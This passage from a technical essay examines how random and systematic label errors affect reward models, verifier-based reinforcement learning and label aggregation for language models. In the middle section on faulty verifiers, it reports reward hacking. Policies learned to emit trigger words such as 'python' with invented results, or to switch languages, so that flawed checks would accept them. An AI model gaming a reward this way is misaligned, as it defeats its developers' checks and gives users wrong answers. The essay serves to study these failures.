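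Another participant objected that the student may not have copied every error it shares with the supervisor. Some questions are hard for both models, and models with similar training have similar weaknesses. Suppose a student trained on correct labels would score 80%. Even if its errors were unrelated to the supervisor's, it would share 20% of them, which accounts for 8 of the 28 points, and shared difficulty would account for more.

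*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of overlap with a statistic that is zero when two models agree only as often as their accuracies predict. Among popular language models, this overlap rose with capability, although no model in that comparison was supervising another. Goel and colleagues also trained strong students on weak supervisors' labels and found that students gained more on tasks where they differed more from the supervisor.

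The share of the performance gap that students fail to recover measures the harm better than shared errors do. It compares a student with the same model trained on correct labels, so difficulty common to both models cancels out. By this measure, students trained on weak labels missed roughly nine tenths of the possible improvement in reward modelling. The measure doesn't separate the loss due to predictable errors from the loss due to noise.

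### Labels of equal accuracy

To test how much the type of error matters, the OpenAI researchers made sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong on different items. In the simplest version, every model was a linear classifier using features that a mid-sized language model had computed for science questions. Students had all the features and supervisors only some, so a student could reproduce its supervisor's predictions exactly. Students trained on about 13,000 of their supervisors' labels were hardly more accurate than the supervisors. The researchers then took correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match each supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels.

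A third version combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to one supervisor's labels. The students ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so training had removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones.

The researchers repeated the comparison with full language models on ordinary language tasks. They always flipped the same number of correct labels, but chose which ones to flip at random, by prompt length, or by how confident a well-trained model was. The students' accuracy varied widely. Students fitted the errors quickly when the flips followed prompt length, but often kept improving throughout training when the flips were random. In an extreme test, the researchers put the supervisor's answer into the prompt, which made copying trivial. The students recovered about 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

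As with Wu's targeted swaps, datasets with the same overall error rate can have very different local error rates. If 20% of labels are wrong and all the errors fall on the longest fifth of prompts, every label in that fifth is wrong.

### Rewards flipped at random or by a rule

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) made a similar comparison for reinforcement learning in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They used verifiable rewards on mathematics problems, where a program compares each final answer with an answer key. The policy writes 16 answers to each problem. Training raises the probability of answers whose reward is above the average for that problem and lowers the probability of the rest. Each update to the policy's weights is the sum of these adjustments over a batch of problems.

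Wilson and colleagues computed two updates from the same set of answers, one using the correct rewards and the other using corrupted rewards. They measured agreement by the cosine of the angle between the two updates. A value of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and a negative value means they partly oppose each other. The estimates can go slightly above 1 because they are corrected for the limited number of problems.

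They flipped rewards either at random or by a rule based on length, which reversed the rewards of the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. The results for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters were:

| Rewards flipped | Agreement with random flips | Agreement with flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Flipping 20% of rewards at random did not change the direction of the update. Flipping 20% by length turned it by about 73 degrees, and at 31% the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. In the other four models, agreement with the correct update also fell steadily as more rewards were flipped by length, but it stayed near 1 with random flips.

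The comparison matches the number of flipped rewards, but perhaps not their influence on training. Each answer's contribution to the update is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes. Long answers may therefore contribute more than short ones, and the rule selects which rewards to flip by answer length. This could have changed the exact figures, but it seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

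### Why a shared direction survives

Random flips change average rewards by the same formula as they change preference probabilities. If each reward flips with probability e, a reward that should be r (1 or 0) becomes e + (1 − 2e)r on average. Subtracting the average reward for the problem removes e, which is the same for every answer, and leaves the correct centred reward multiplied by 1 − 2e. The update is a sum over answers weighted by these centred rewards, so the expected update is also 1 − 2e times the correct one. With 20% of rewards flipped, the expected update points in the same direction as the correct one and is 60% as long.

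An actual batch differs from this average, and the size of the difference depends on how vectors add. Suppose that B vectors have a typical length s, and that ρ measures how closely they line up with one another on average. The squared length of their sum is

B × s² × (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

If ρ is zero, the length of the sum grows only as the square root of B, because the vectors mostly cancel, but if ρ is positive, it eventually grows in proportion to B.

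Wilson and colleagues apply this formula to a batch of B problems in which a fraction e have wrong labels. For each error, they keep only the part at right angles to the correct update, since that part changes the direction. Dividing the total of these errors by the correct update gives the relative size of the misdirection, R:

R² = e × (s_error² / s_correct²) × (1 + (eB − 1)ρ_error) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_correct)

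When the errors share no direction, ρ_error is zero and R falls towards zero as the batch grows, whatever the error rate. When they do share a direction, R approaches a floor:

R → e × (s_error / s_correct) × √(ρ_error / ρ_correct)

For example, suppose 20% of problems have errors, errors and correct contributions are equally long, and ρ_correct is 0.02. If the errors share no direction, R is 0.18 in a batch of 256 problems and 0.03 in a batch of 10,000. If they line up as closely as the correct contributions, R is 0.26 in the smaller batch and 0.20 in the larger one, and increasing the batch further has almost no effect. In the experiment with 20% of rewards flipped by length, the errors lined up about five times as closely as the correct contributions.

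This analysis covers one update at a time, and Wilson and colleagues did not train a policy on the flipped rewards. Other results in the paper indicate that updating in the correct direction doesn't guarantee an equally good policy. They trained a model on a majority-vote reward, which treats the policy's most common answer to a problem as correct. The updates agreed almost perfectly with the correct ones, at the start and after 20 steps. But over those 20 steps, the accuracy of the model's majority answers on a mathematics benchmark rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% for training on correct rewards.

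### Training with a faulty verifier

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained policies for 500 steps with verifiers that made known errors. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, so the researchers could always compute the true accuracy. They ran each test on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and an OLMo model with 7 billion. Before training, the models answered 21% and 16% of questions correctly. Their final accuracy was:

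| Verifier's error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

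The two trigger words had different effects because the policies that learned them produced different kinds of answers. The policy that learned to write "Certainly" usually went on to reason correctly, so accuracy improved for a while. Progress stopped once nearly every answer earned the reward, because training could no longer favour correct answers. The policy that learned to write "python" produced code followed by an invented result. These answers were wrong but always earned the reward, so training reinforced them until correct reasoning had almost disappeared.

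Egashira and colleagues tested this explanation with 51 three-word triggers. The outcome depended mainly on how often the policy used the phrase before training and on whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Answers containing "reason step by" were worse than average by about the same amount as answers containing "let me verify". But "reason step by" appeared in 13% of answers, and using it as a trigger reduced final accuracy to 2%. With "let me verify", which appeared in 6%, the policy reached 89% accuracy, almost as high as with a correct verifier.

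An error rate measured before training is a poor guide to the result, because the rate of random errors stays constant while the rate of systematic errors changes as the policy learns which answers trigger them. When the verifier accepted answers close to the correct value, its rate of accepting wrong answers rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. In another test, the verifier accepted near misses only above the correct value or only below it. A developer comparing the two verifiers on a fixed set of answers would have chosen this one for its lower initial error rate, but it led to worse final accuracy, especially for OLMo.

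### Harmless bias and harmful noise

Some systematic errors in these experiments did little damage. When the verifier rejected a common format, the policy switched to another format and then learned normally. In a more extreme case, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was almost all of them. Qwen began answering in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language, and both then improved at arithmetic. But arithmetic accuracy doesn't measure all the damage, since a policy that answers English questions in Chinese would be a failure for most users.

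Wrongly accepting answers also does little harm if the policy can't exploit it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the trigger word "python" during training, so it learned as though the verifier had no error. When the trigger worked only half the time, the original models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. A verifier that accepted any answer within a certain range of lengths mostly just slowed training, because the policy struggled to hit that range reliably.

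Random errors can do lasting damage. Randomly rejecting half of the correct answers reduced OLMo's final accuracy by 13.5 points, while systematically rejecting one format reduced it by half a point.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, found the same mixture in a review of 58 studies on faulty verifiers. They conclude that the structure of the errors determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, and the error rate determines how severe that outcome is. In one of the more favourable results they cite, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions reduced a Qwen model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In experiments with a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, however, random flips reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may have come from leaving out a standard limit on the size of each update,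 since restoring it recovered about 6 points. More training doesn't necessarily make up for random noise under a KL penalty, because the noise acts like a heavier penalty, as flipped preference labels do.

The review also includes systematic errors from real verifiers. Incomplete software tests, which accept some incorrect programs, raised the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. Using the model's own wrong answers as the answer key caused larger losses, averaging 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and 9.8 points when all of it was. One language model used as a judge tended to accept answers that opened with a standard reasoning phrase, and the policy trained against it ended up writing "Thought Process:" as its output 94% of the time.

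Gupta and Joshi warn that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. They conclude that, in general, an error is most dangerous when it rewards bad answers that the policy can learn to produce on demand. Even with the narrow evidence, this conclusion is more useful than a simple ranking of random and systematic errors.

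### A "systematic" shift without a direction

One experiment on learned reward models appears to contradict these findings. Afsharrad and colleagues, whose test with random grades appeared in the previous section, also tested what they call systematic shift noise, in which they moved a share of the grades by one step. The grades run from −3 for "significantly worse" to +3 for "significantly better". Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84% with the original data and stayed between 81% and 85% with the shifted data, even when they moved every grade. They concluded that their method absorbs systematic biases.

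But each grade had an equal chance of moving up or down, so the errors had no common direction, apart from a slight pull towards the middle because grades at the ends of the scale could move only inwards. The shifts also could not reverse a preference, since a grade of +1 could become 0 or +2 but not −1. By the definitions used here, this is a mild form of random noise, so the result provides little evidence about bias.

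A test of annotator bias would instead shift each grade toward the longer answer. "About equal" would become "slightly better" for the longer answer, and a slight preference for the shorter answer would become a tie. Afsharrad and colleagues' method learns cut-off points that convert differences in reward into grades. Adjusting those points could correct for annotators who exaggerate every preference, because the same correction applies to every pair. It could not correct for a bias toward longer answers, because the size of that error depends on the two answers.

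### From verifiers to learned reward models

The result about shared direction should carry over well to learned reward models, because it depends only on how errors add up. The result that random errors are harmless carries over less well. A noisy verifier makes a new random error each time it checks an answer, so a policy can't learn to exploit any particular one. Random errors in preference labels affect a reward model only during training, after which it gives the same answer the same score every time. If limited data leaves some of the label noise in those scores, the errors repeat and the policy can learn to exploit them.

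The dramatic collapses are also harder to generalize to ordinary biases. In the "python" experiment, a single word earned the full reward regardless of the answer's quality, whereas a bias toward length normally adds to a score that still depends on accuracy. Wilson and colleagues tested a publicly available reward model whose errors were strongly aligned across problems, yet its update had an agreement of 0.98 with the correct one. They measured this at the start of training on mathematics problems, before a policy could exploit the reward model's biases.

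The harm done by a bias that annotators share depends on how far the policy can increase the property they favour. The reward model described earlier gives a weight of 2 to accuracy and 0.8 to length. If only accuracy matters, and accuracy and length vary independently and equally among a policy's answers, following normal distributions, best-of-N with this model achieves 93% of the improvement in accuracy that a perfect reward model would give. If length varies three times as much as accuracy, the figure falls to 64%. With unlimited data, random label flips at any rate below one half would leave it at 100%. Reinforcement learning can increase length further than best-of-N, because it changes the policy itself and can make long answers steadily more common.

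## Can repeated labels separate noise from bias?

The harm a label error does depends on whether other errors lean the same way. A developer can't tell this from a single label on a single pair, but can learn more from several labels on the same pair. Label aggregation combines these labels into one verdict, and the simplest method is to count votes.

### Majority voting

Suppose each annotator independently picks a certain answer with probability p. A majority of three picks it when all three do or when exactly two do, so the probability is

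p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

In one pair from the earlier example, the answer that is one unit more accurate gets 73% of the labels when 20% of labels are flipped at random. In another pair, the longer but slightly less accurate answer gets 57% of the labels when annotators share a preference for length.

| Annotators per pair | Random flips: majority picks the better answer | Shared taste: majority picks the worse answer |
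|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 11 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 101 | over 0.999 | 0.93 |

Voting amplifies the majority label. It removes random flips, but it also turns a slight bias toward the wrong label into a near-certain error.

Even where the majority is right, voting distorts the size of the reward. The true log-odds of the first pair are 2, and random flips cut them to 0.99. Using the majority label from three annotators raises them to 1.5, but using eleven annotators raises them to 2.9, well above the true value. A developer who wants meaningful margins should therefore train on the individual labels or the share of votes, rather than on the majority label alone.

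A reward model already averages over similar pairs, so labeling three pairs once each can also average out noise, and it costs the same as labeling one pair three times. The stronger reason to pay for repeated labels is that they provide information about the annotators.

### Estimating errors without an answer key

A majority vote gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979) found a way to weight them differently in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were working on a medical problem, in which several observers record the same facts about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. Their model is still the usual starting point for combining labels.

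The model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each label given each possible truth. For preference pairs the matrix is two by two, and the bias it captures depends on how the developer codes the labels. If the possible truths are "left answer better" and "right answer better", the matrix captures a habit of clicking on one side. To capture a preference for longer answers, the developer has to recode every label as a vote for the longer or the shorter answer. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) matches equal error rates in the matrix to symmetric noise and unequal rates to class-dependent noise.

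Fitting the model means alternating between two estimates. The developer starts with a guess at the truth for every pair, usually the majority vote, and fills in each annotator's matrix by counting how the labels compare with the guesses. The developer then uses the matrices to estimate the truth again, multiplying together the evidence from each label:

odds that A is better = prior odds × product over annotators of P(label if A is better) / P(label if B is better)

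New truths give new matrices, and the cycle repeats until the numbers settle.

For example, suppose one annotator's estimated accuracy is 90%, two others' is 60%, and the prior odds are even. The first annotator prefers answer A and the other two prefer B. A majority vote would choose B. The model multiplies 9 (0.9/0.1) by 2/3 (0.4/0.6) twice, which gives odds of 4 to 1 for A, or a probability of 0.8. When the model next updates its accuracy estimates, this pair counts as 0.8 of a correct label for the first annotator and 0.2 for each of the others.

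Annotators' accuracy can be estimated without knowing the correct answers, from how often the annotators agree. An annotator's skill s is twice their accuracy minus one, so guessing gives 0 and perfect labelling gives 1. Two annotators who err independently agree on a fraction (1 + s₁s₂)/2 of pairs. In the example the skills are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so the first annotator agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the other two agree with each other 52% of the time. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting one gives the products of their skills, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The first annotator's squared skill is then 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so their skill is 0.8.

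This takes a fair amount of overlap. Distinguishing 52% agreement from 50% at two standard errors requires about 2,500 pairs that both annotators labelled.

It also takes two assumptions. The first is that annotators are better than chance on the whole. This is needed because the square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, and skills of −0.8, −0.2 and −0.2 produce the same agreement rates as 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 but with every verdict reversed. The second is that errors are independent once the truth is fixed, since the agreement formula holds only if they are. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption. The original paper did not prove that votes determine the matrices, but later researchers did, using tensor methods. The fitting procedure guarantees only a locally best answer, according to *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods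 for Crowdsourcing* (2018).

### One biased annotator, or all of them

Under these assumptions, the model is good at finding an annotator whose taste differs from everyone else's. Suppose ten people compare pairs of answers, one longer than the other, and pick the better one. Nine of them are right 80% of the time, whether the better answer is the longer or the shorter one. The tenth likes length, and picks the longer answer 95% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse. The majority of the other nine is right on 98% of pairs, so comparing the tenth annotator's labels with the majority's soon reveals the preference for longer answers.

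The model uses information from the tenth annotator that would be lost if we discarded their votes. A vote for the longer answer from one of the other nine multiplies the odds that it is better by 4, while the same vote from the tenth multiplies them by only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. But a vote for the shorter answer from the tenth multiplies the odds that the shorter answer is better by 0.40/0.05, or 8, because an annotator who favors length rarely picks the shorter answer when the longer one is better.

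Now suppose all ten annotators share a preference for longer answers. They pick the longer answer 90% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse, and it is better in half of the pairs. In principle, the Dawid–Skene model can still recover these rates because it allows the error rate to depend on which answer is better. Given these rates, if two of three annotators pick the longer answer, the shorter one is better with probability 0.64.

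But the same votes could also arise if the longer answer were better in every pair, with annotators right 90% of the time on the easy half of the pairs and 60% of the time on the hard half. Many successors to Dawid and Skene's model allow for such differences in difficulty. In a common form, the chance of a correct label is σ(annotator ability × item ease). Adding difficulty is sensible because annotators make more errors on close pairs. Here, though, it leads the model to rate the longer answer as better in every pair.

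The two explanations assign the same probability to every pattern of votes, so adding annotators cannot distinguish them. A developer who assumes that annotators beat chance on both kinds of pair would rule out the correct explanation. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether votes can determine the models that include difficulty and ability.

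Neither a reward model nor an aggregation model can separate the true reward from a taste that all annotators share. In an aggregation model, the truth is defined as whatever best explains the votes, so it includes the shared taste.

### How many annotators is a panel worth?

Between one odd annotator and a taste common to all lies the usual case, in which annotators share some of their errors. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If n annotators are equally reliable and the average correlation between their errors is r, the average of their errors varies as much as it would with

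n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent annotators. As n grows, this effective number approaches 1/r and stops there. With a correlation of 0.1, no panel of any size is worth more than ten independent people.

Developers increasingly use language models as annotators, but the models' errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify how pairs of sentences relate, taking the majority label of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Their majority vote was correct 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and roughly 94% for nine independent judges with the same individual error rates. When all nine models agreed,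 they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Kohli simulated independent judges who found the same sentences hard, measuring difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed. This shared difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer measure. Choosing models from different companies did not help, since the three most closely correlated pairs each combined models from two companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

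The result also holds for preference pairs. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, the nine models were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges, and their majority vote scored 92.7%, compared with 95.5% for the best single model. The Dawid–Skene model did not help there, and on the first task it scored 70.7%, slightly below a plain vote. This is expected when errors violate its independence assumption, because it estimates accuracy from agreement and so gives more weight to judges who share mistakes.

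People did better in the same study, where ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. However, this comparison is biased in people's favor because the human majority also served as the answer key, so any mistake that most people made counted as correct.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each got 91–93% right, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 on a larger set of pairs and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Combining strong and weak models raised this effective number to 3.8, but the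 combined panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three strong models alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

Ignoring the correlation also makes comparisons look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues drew sets of 100 pairs from one RewardBench category. When they counted all 1,000 votes in a set as separate observations, 79% of the sets showed a statistically significant difference between the preferred and rejected answers, compared with 52% when they counted each pair once.

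A single average correlation can also mislead. In the same experiments, when errors were concentrated in one vulnerable group of judges, the average correlation sometimes fell while majority decisions became less reliable. No fixed voting rule tested was best both for this pattern and for errors spread across the whole panel. The paper recommends choosing the rule on a small set of trusted examples. Estimating r in the formula requires such examples anyway, because r is a correlation between errors, and errors can't be counted without knowing some of the correct answers.

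### Shared working conditions

No one has measured r for the people who label preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who proposed the hypothesis about distressed raters, imagine 1,000 raters in groups of 200, each group with the same employer, schedule and material. If errors within a group had a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 raters would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

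Their arithmetic also separates correlation from bias. Suppose raters produce a fifth of the labels in a strained state, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting answer. Overall preference for that answer rises by 3 points, whether the correlation is zero or 0.2. Correlation changes the precision of the estimate. As long as the strain persists, adding more raters does not reduce the 3-point rise.

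All of these values are illustrative. The evidence that annotators suffer strain comes mostly from content moderation, and none of it shows that strain changes preference labels. If strain does change them, a rater's choices should drift during a session, and raters under the same conditions should drift together. Repeated labels could test both predictions. If labels stay stable once the analyst accounts for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, the hypothesis loses support.

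### When disagreement is not error

Voting and the Dawid–Skene model both assume that each pair has one right answer. Many researchers reject this for subjective judgements. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, argues that statistical models often misclassify differences in values as errors. Its evidence includes a finding that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group.

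The pattern of disagreement can also help separate noise from bias. Random errors should be spread across the categories, but *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Agaba and Amiyo, 2026) found that 42.6% of all disagreement in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, was between "hateful" and "offensive". Annotators who draw the line between those categories in different places would produce this pattern. The evidence isn't conclusive, since adjacent categories are also the easiest to confuse by accident.

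One person can also find two answers acceptable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compared ratings from people who had to choose one option with ratings that list every option a person considers reasonable. They prove that, unless the instructions say what to do when several options fit, the full lists cannot be recovered from the forced choices, however many ratings are collected. On a toxicity task, the language model that best matched people's full lists ranked seventh of eight when the test used forced choices.

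If a minority of annotators holds a consistent view, the Dawid–Skene model assigns them a high error rate and gives their labels less weight. Filters for careless workers make a similar mistake. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested several on subjective tasks and found that they often removed people who disagreed and kept spammers. Many spammers give the same response repeatedly, so their labels can be less random than those of honest annotators. Once a filter removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average label moved further from its true value.

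However, some disagreement plainly does not reflect values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in the PRISM dataset where one person had rated the same exchange more than once. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100 on three occasions. For 20% of the 683 identical or nearly identical items that the same person had rated twice, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

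Ghafouri and colleagues' best-known claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five using *PluriHarms*, a dataset of 150 prompts that 100 people rated for harm. According to their appendix, panels from the more consistent half of annotators reversed 17 verdicts compared with panels drawn from everyone, and panels from the less consistent half reversed 11. These add up to 28 of 150, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure appears to combine two separate comparisons. Filtering out the less consistent half alone changed 11% of verdicts. PluriHarms' designers also aimed for prompts that divide people, so verdicts should flip more easily there than in ordinary data.

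The less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistent annotators lean systematically toward lower ratings. If so, dropping or keeping them changes what the reward favors as well as how noisy it is. But the study measures inconsistency as the spread of one person's ratings across different prompts on the same theme, relative to that person's usual spread. Someone who sees real differences between those prompts will look inconsistent, while someone who rates them all near 100 will look consistent because ratings at the top of the scale have no room to vary. This may explain part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings. The study also has no correct answer for each prompt, so it can't show that filtering out inconsistent annotators makes the verdicts better.

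Asking the same annotator to label the same item twice is still the most direct way to separate noise from everything else, because an accidental error seldom recurs, whereas a value or a taste should. But repeated labels can't show whether a stable preference is a legitimate value or a bias. An annotator who always prefers longer answers and one who always applies a strict standard of harm would both repeat their labels. Deciding which of them is in error requires deciding what the reward model is supposed to represent, which can't be done with statistics alone.

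### What preference datasets leave out

Most preference data cannot support any of these methods. The standard format that Liu and colleagues set out has one label per pair and no record of who gave it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that timestamps are often available, but rater identities are not reliably available and records of what raters had seen earlier are usually missing. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reviewed safety datasets in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* and found that most do not report where raters come from or what culture they belong to.

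Repeats cost little compared with the original labelling. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each annotator 5–8% of items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to the original $5,000.

Rater identities would help even without repeats, because the reward model lets a developer compare annotators who never saw the same pair. The developer can fit one common reward and give each annotator a separate weight on length. If one annotator's choices imply a weight of 0.8 and another's imply 0.2, the developer learns that the two differ by 0.6, but still can't tell whether the correct weight is 0.8, 0.2 or zero.

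## Do methods for noisy labels also repair biased ones?

A developer who suspects label errors but has no repeated labels usually has to deal with the errors during training. Researchers have adapted several methods for this from work on noisy labels. Each method assumes something about which labels are wrong or how often, and these assumptions fit random flips much better than labels skewed by a taste that annotators share.

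### Correcting for a known error rate

If each label flips with a known probability e, below one half, a developer can change the loss so that the flips cancel out on average. The corrected loss has to satisfy two equations, one for each possible truth:

(1 − e) × corrected(true label) + e × corrected(opposite label) = loss(true label)

(1 − e) × corrected(opposite label) + e × corrected(true label) = loss(opposite label)

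Solving them gives

corrected(label) = ((1 − e) × loss(label) − e × loss(flipped label)) / (1 − 2e)

Natarajan and colleagues published a correction for noisy labels in classifiers in 2013. At an error rate of 20%, it multiplies the loss on the recorded label by 1.33 and subtracts a third of the loss on the opposite label. In 2024, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied it to DPO and called the result robust DPO. In DPO, the reward for an answer in the Bradley–Terry loss is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of that answer to the reference model's. The same correction also works for a separate reward model.

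Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the loss on the opposite label equals the loss on the recorded label plus the margin, so the corrected loss is the ordinary loss minus e/(1 − 2e) times the margin, where e is the error rate. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) show in *When Human Preferences Flip* how this affects training. An ordinary pair changes the scores in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the recorded label, while a corrected pair changes them in proportion to 1 − p + e/(1 − 2e). At a 20% error rate, this second factor never falls below a third, however confident the model is. When many similar pairs carry both labels, the opposing changes balance at the right margin. With one label per pair, a flexible network can keep widening the margin on every pair, including mislabelled ones, and the corrected loss falls without limit.

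The developer also has to know e. Take the pair with true log-odds of 2, where the better answer gets 73% of the labels after 20% of them flip. With unlimited data, the corrected fit depends on the assumed rate as follows:

| Assumed error rate | Fitted log-odds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 1.30 |
| 20% | 2.00 |
| 25% | 3.10 |
| 30% | no finite value |

Overestimating the rate by five points does more harm here than underestimating it by ten.

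Knowing the average flip rate is not enough if the rate varies. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that half of the pairs differ by one unit of accuracy and half by one unit of fabricated sources, with true weights of 2 and −3. If 15% of labels flip in the first half and 25% in the second, correcting all the labels for the average rate of 20% gives weights of 2.83 and −1.97. A unit of fabrication then offsets 0.69 units of accuracy, when it should offset 1.5. Without correction it would offset 0.82, so the correction moves the ratio further from its true value.

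The correction does worse when annotators share a taste. Annotators who like long answers gave 57% of their labels to an answer that deserved 38%. Their taste changed about 20% of the labels, but correcting for a 20% error rate raises the fitted probability to 62%, even further from the 38% it deserved. The formula moves every probability further from 50% without crossing it, so in a flexible model with enough data, it can't change which answer wins.

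### Losses that need no error rate

A symmetric loss removes the need to know e. Its values for a margin and for the negative of that margin always add up to the same constant. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(margin)), is an example, since the two values add up to 1. If labels flip at rate e, the average sigmoid loss is

(1 − 2e) × loss(true label) + e

The flips rescale the loss and add a constant, so the same reward model fits both the flipped and the clean labels best. This doesn't hold for the usual logistic loss, because the sum of its values for the two possible labels grows with the margin.

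Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) connect this to the trained policy in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. They call a learned reward rank-preserving if it gives a higher score to any answer that is truly better than another. They prove that optimising such a reward under a KL penalty yields a policy with a higher average true reward than the reference model. This happens because better answers get larger multipliers in the formula for the optimal policy given earlier, so probability moves towards them. The resulting policy may still be far from the best achievable. The guarantee also requires that every pair of answers can appear in the training data, so it does not extend to coverage gaps.

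Symmetric losses preserve the order of answers but lose information about the margins between them. With the sigmoid loss, the best margin for a pair is infinite whether the better answer gets 51% or 99% of the labels. The margins of a flexible model trained this way therefore provide little information about how much better one answer is.

The proof of robustness allows the error rate to depend on whether the first or the second answer is better. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. Randomly reordering the answers averages the two error rates, but the average applies to every pair only if errors do not depend on the answers themselves. Annotators who prefer longer answers can meet the theory's condition that both error rates are below one half and still, as in the earlier example, choose the worse answer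 most of the time on some pairs. A symmetric loss then ranks the worse answer first in those pairs, as any other loss would.

Label smoothing also works without an estimate of the error rate, but it adds some of the loss on the opposite label where the correction above subtracts it:

(1 − α) × loss(label) + α × loss(flipped label)

With α at 0.1, the loss on a pair with one label is lowest at a margin of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, so raising the margin further on a mislabelled pair does not reduce the loss. Smoothing therefore limits memorisation. It also shrinks margins that noise has already shrunk. The pair with 73% of labels on the better answer drops from log-odds of 0.99 to 0.77. Because smoothing treats every pair the same way, it cannot reduce a preference for length relative to a preference for accuracy.

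### Removing or reversing suspect labels

Other methods try to find the wrong labels, usually by looking for labels that contradict a trained model's predictions. They do this because networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, and a random error is usually an exception.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders and averaged their margins. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning the models on the whole preferred the answer the annotator had rejected. The researchers also had GPT-4 label a validation set. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Reward models trained only on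 the lowest fifth of the data did worse than guessing, and reversing the labels in that fifth improved them considerably.

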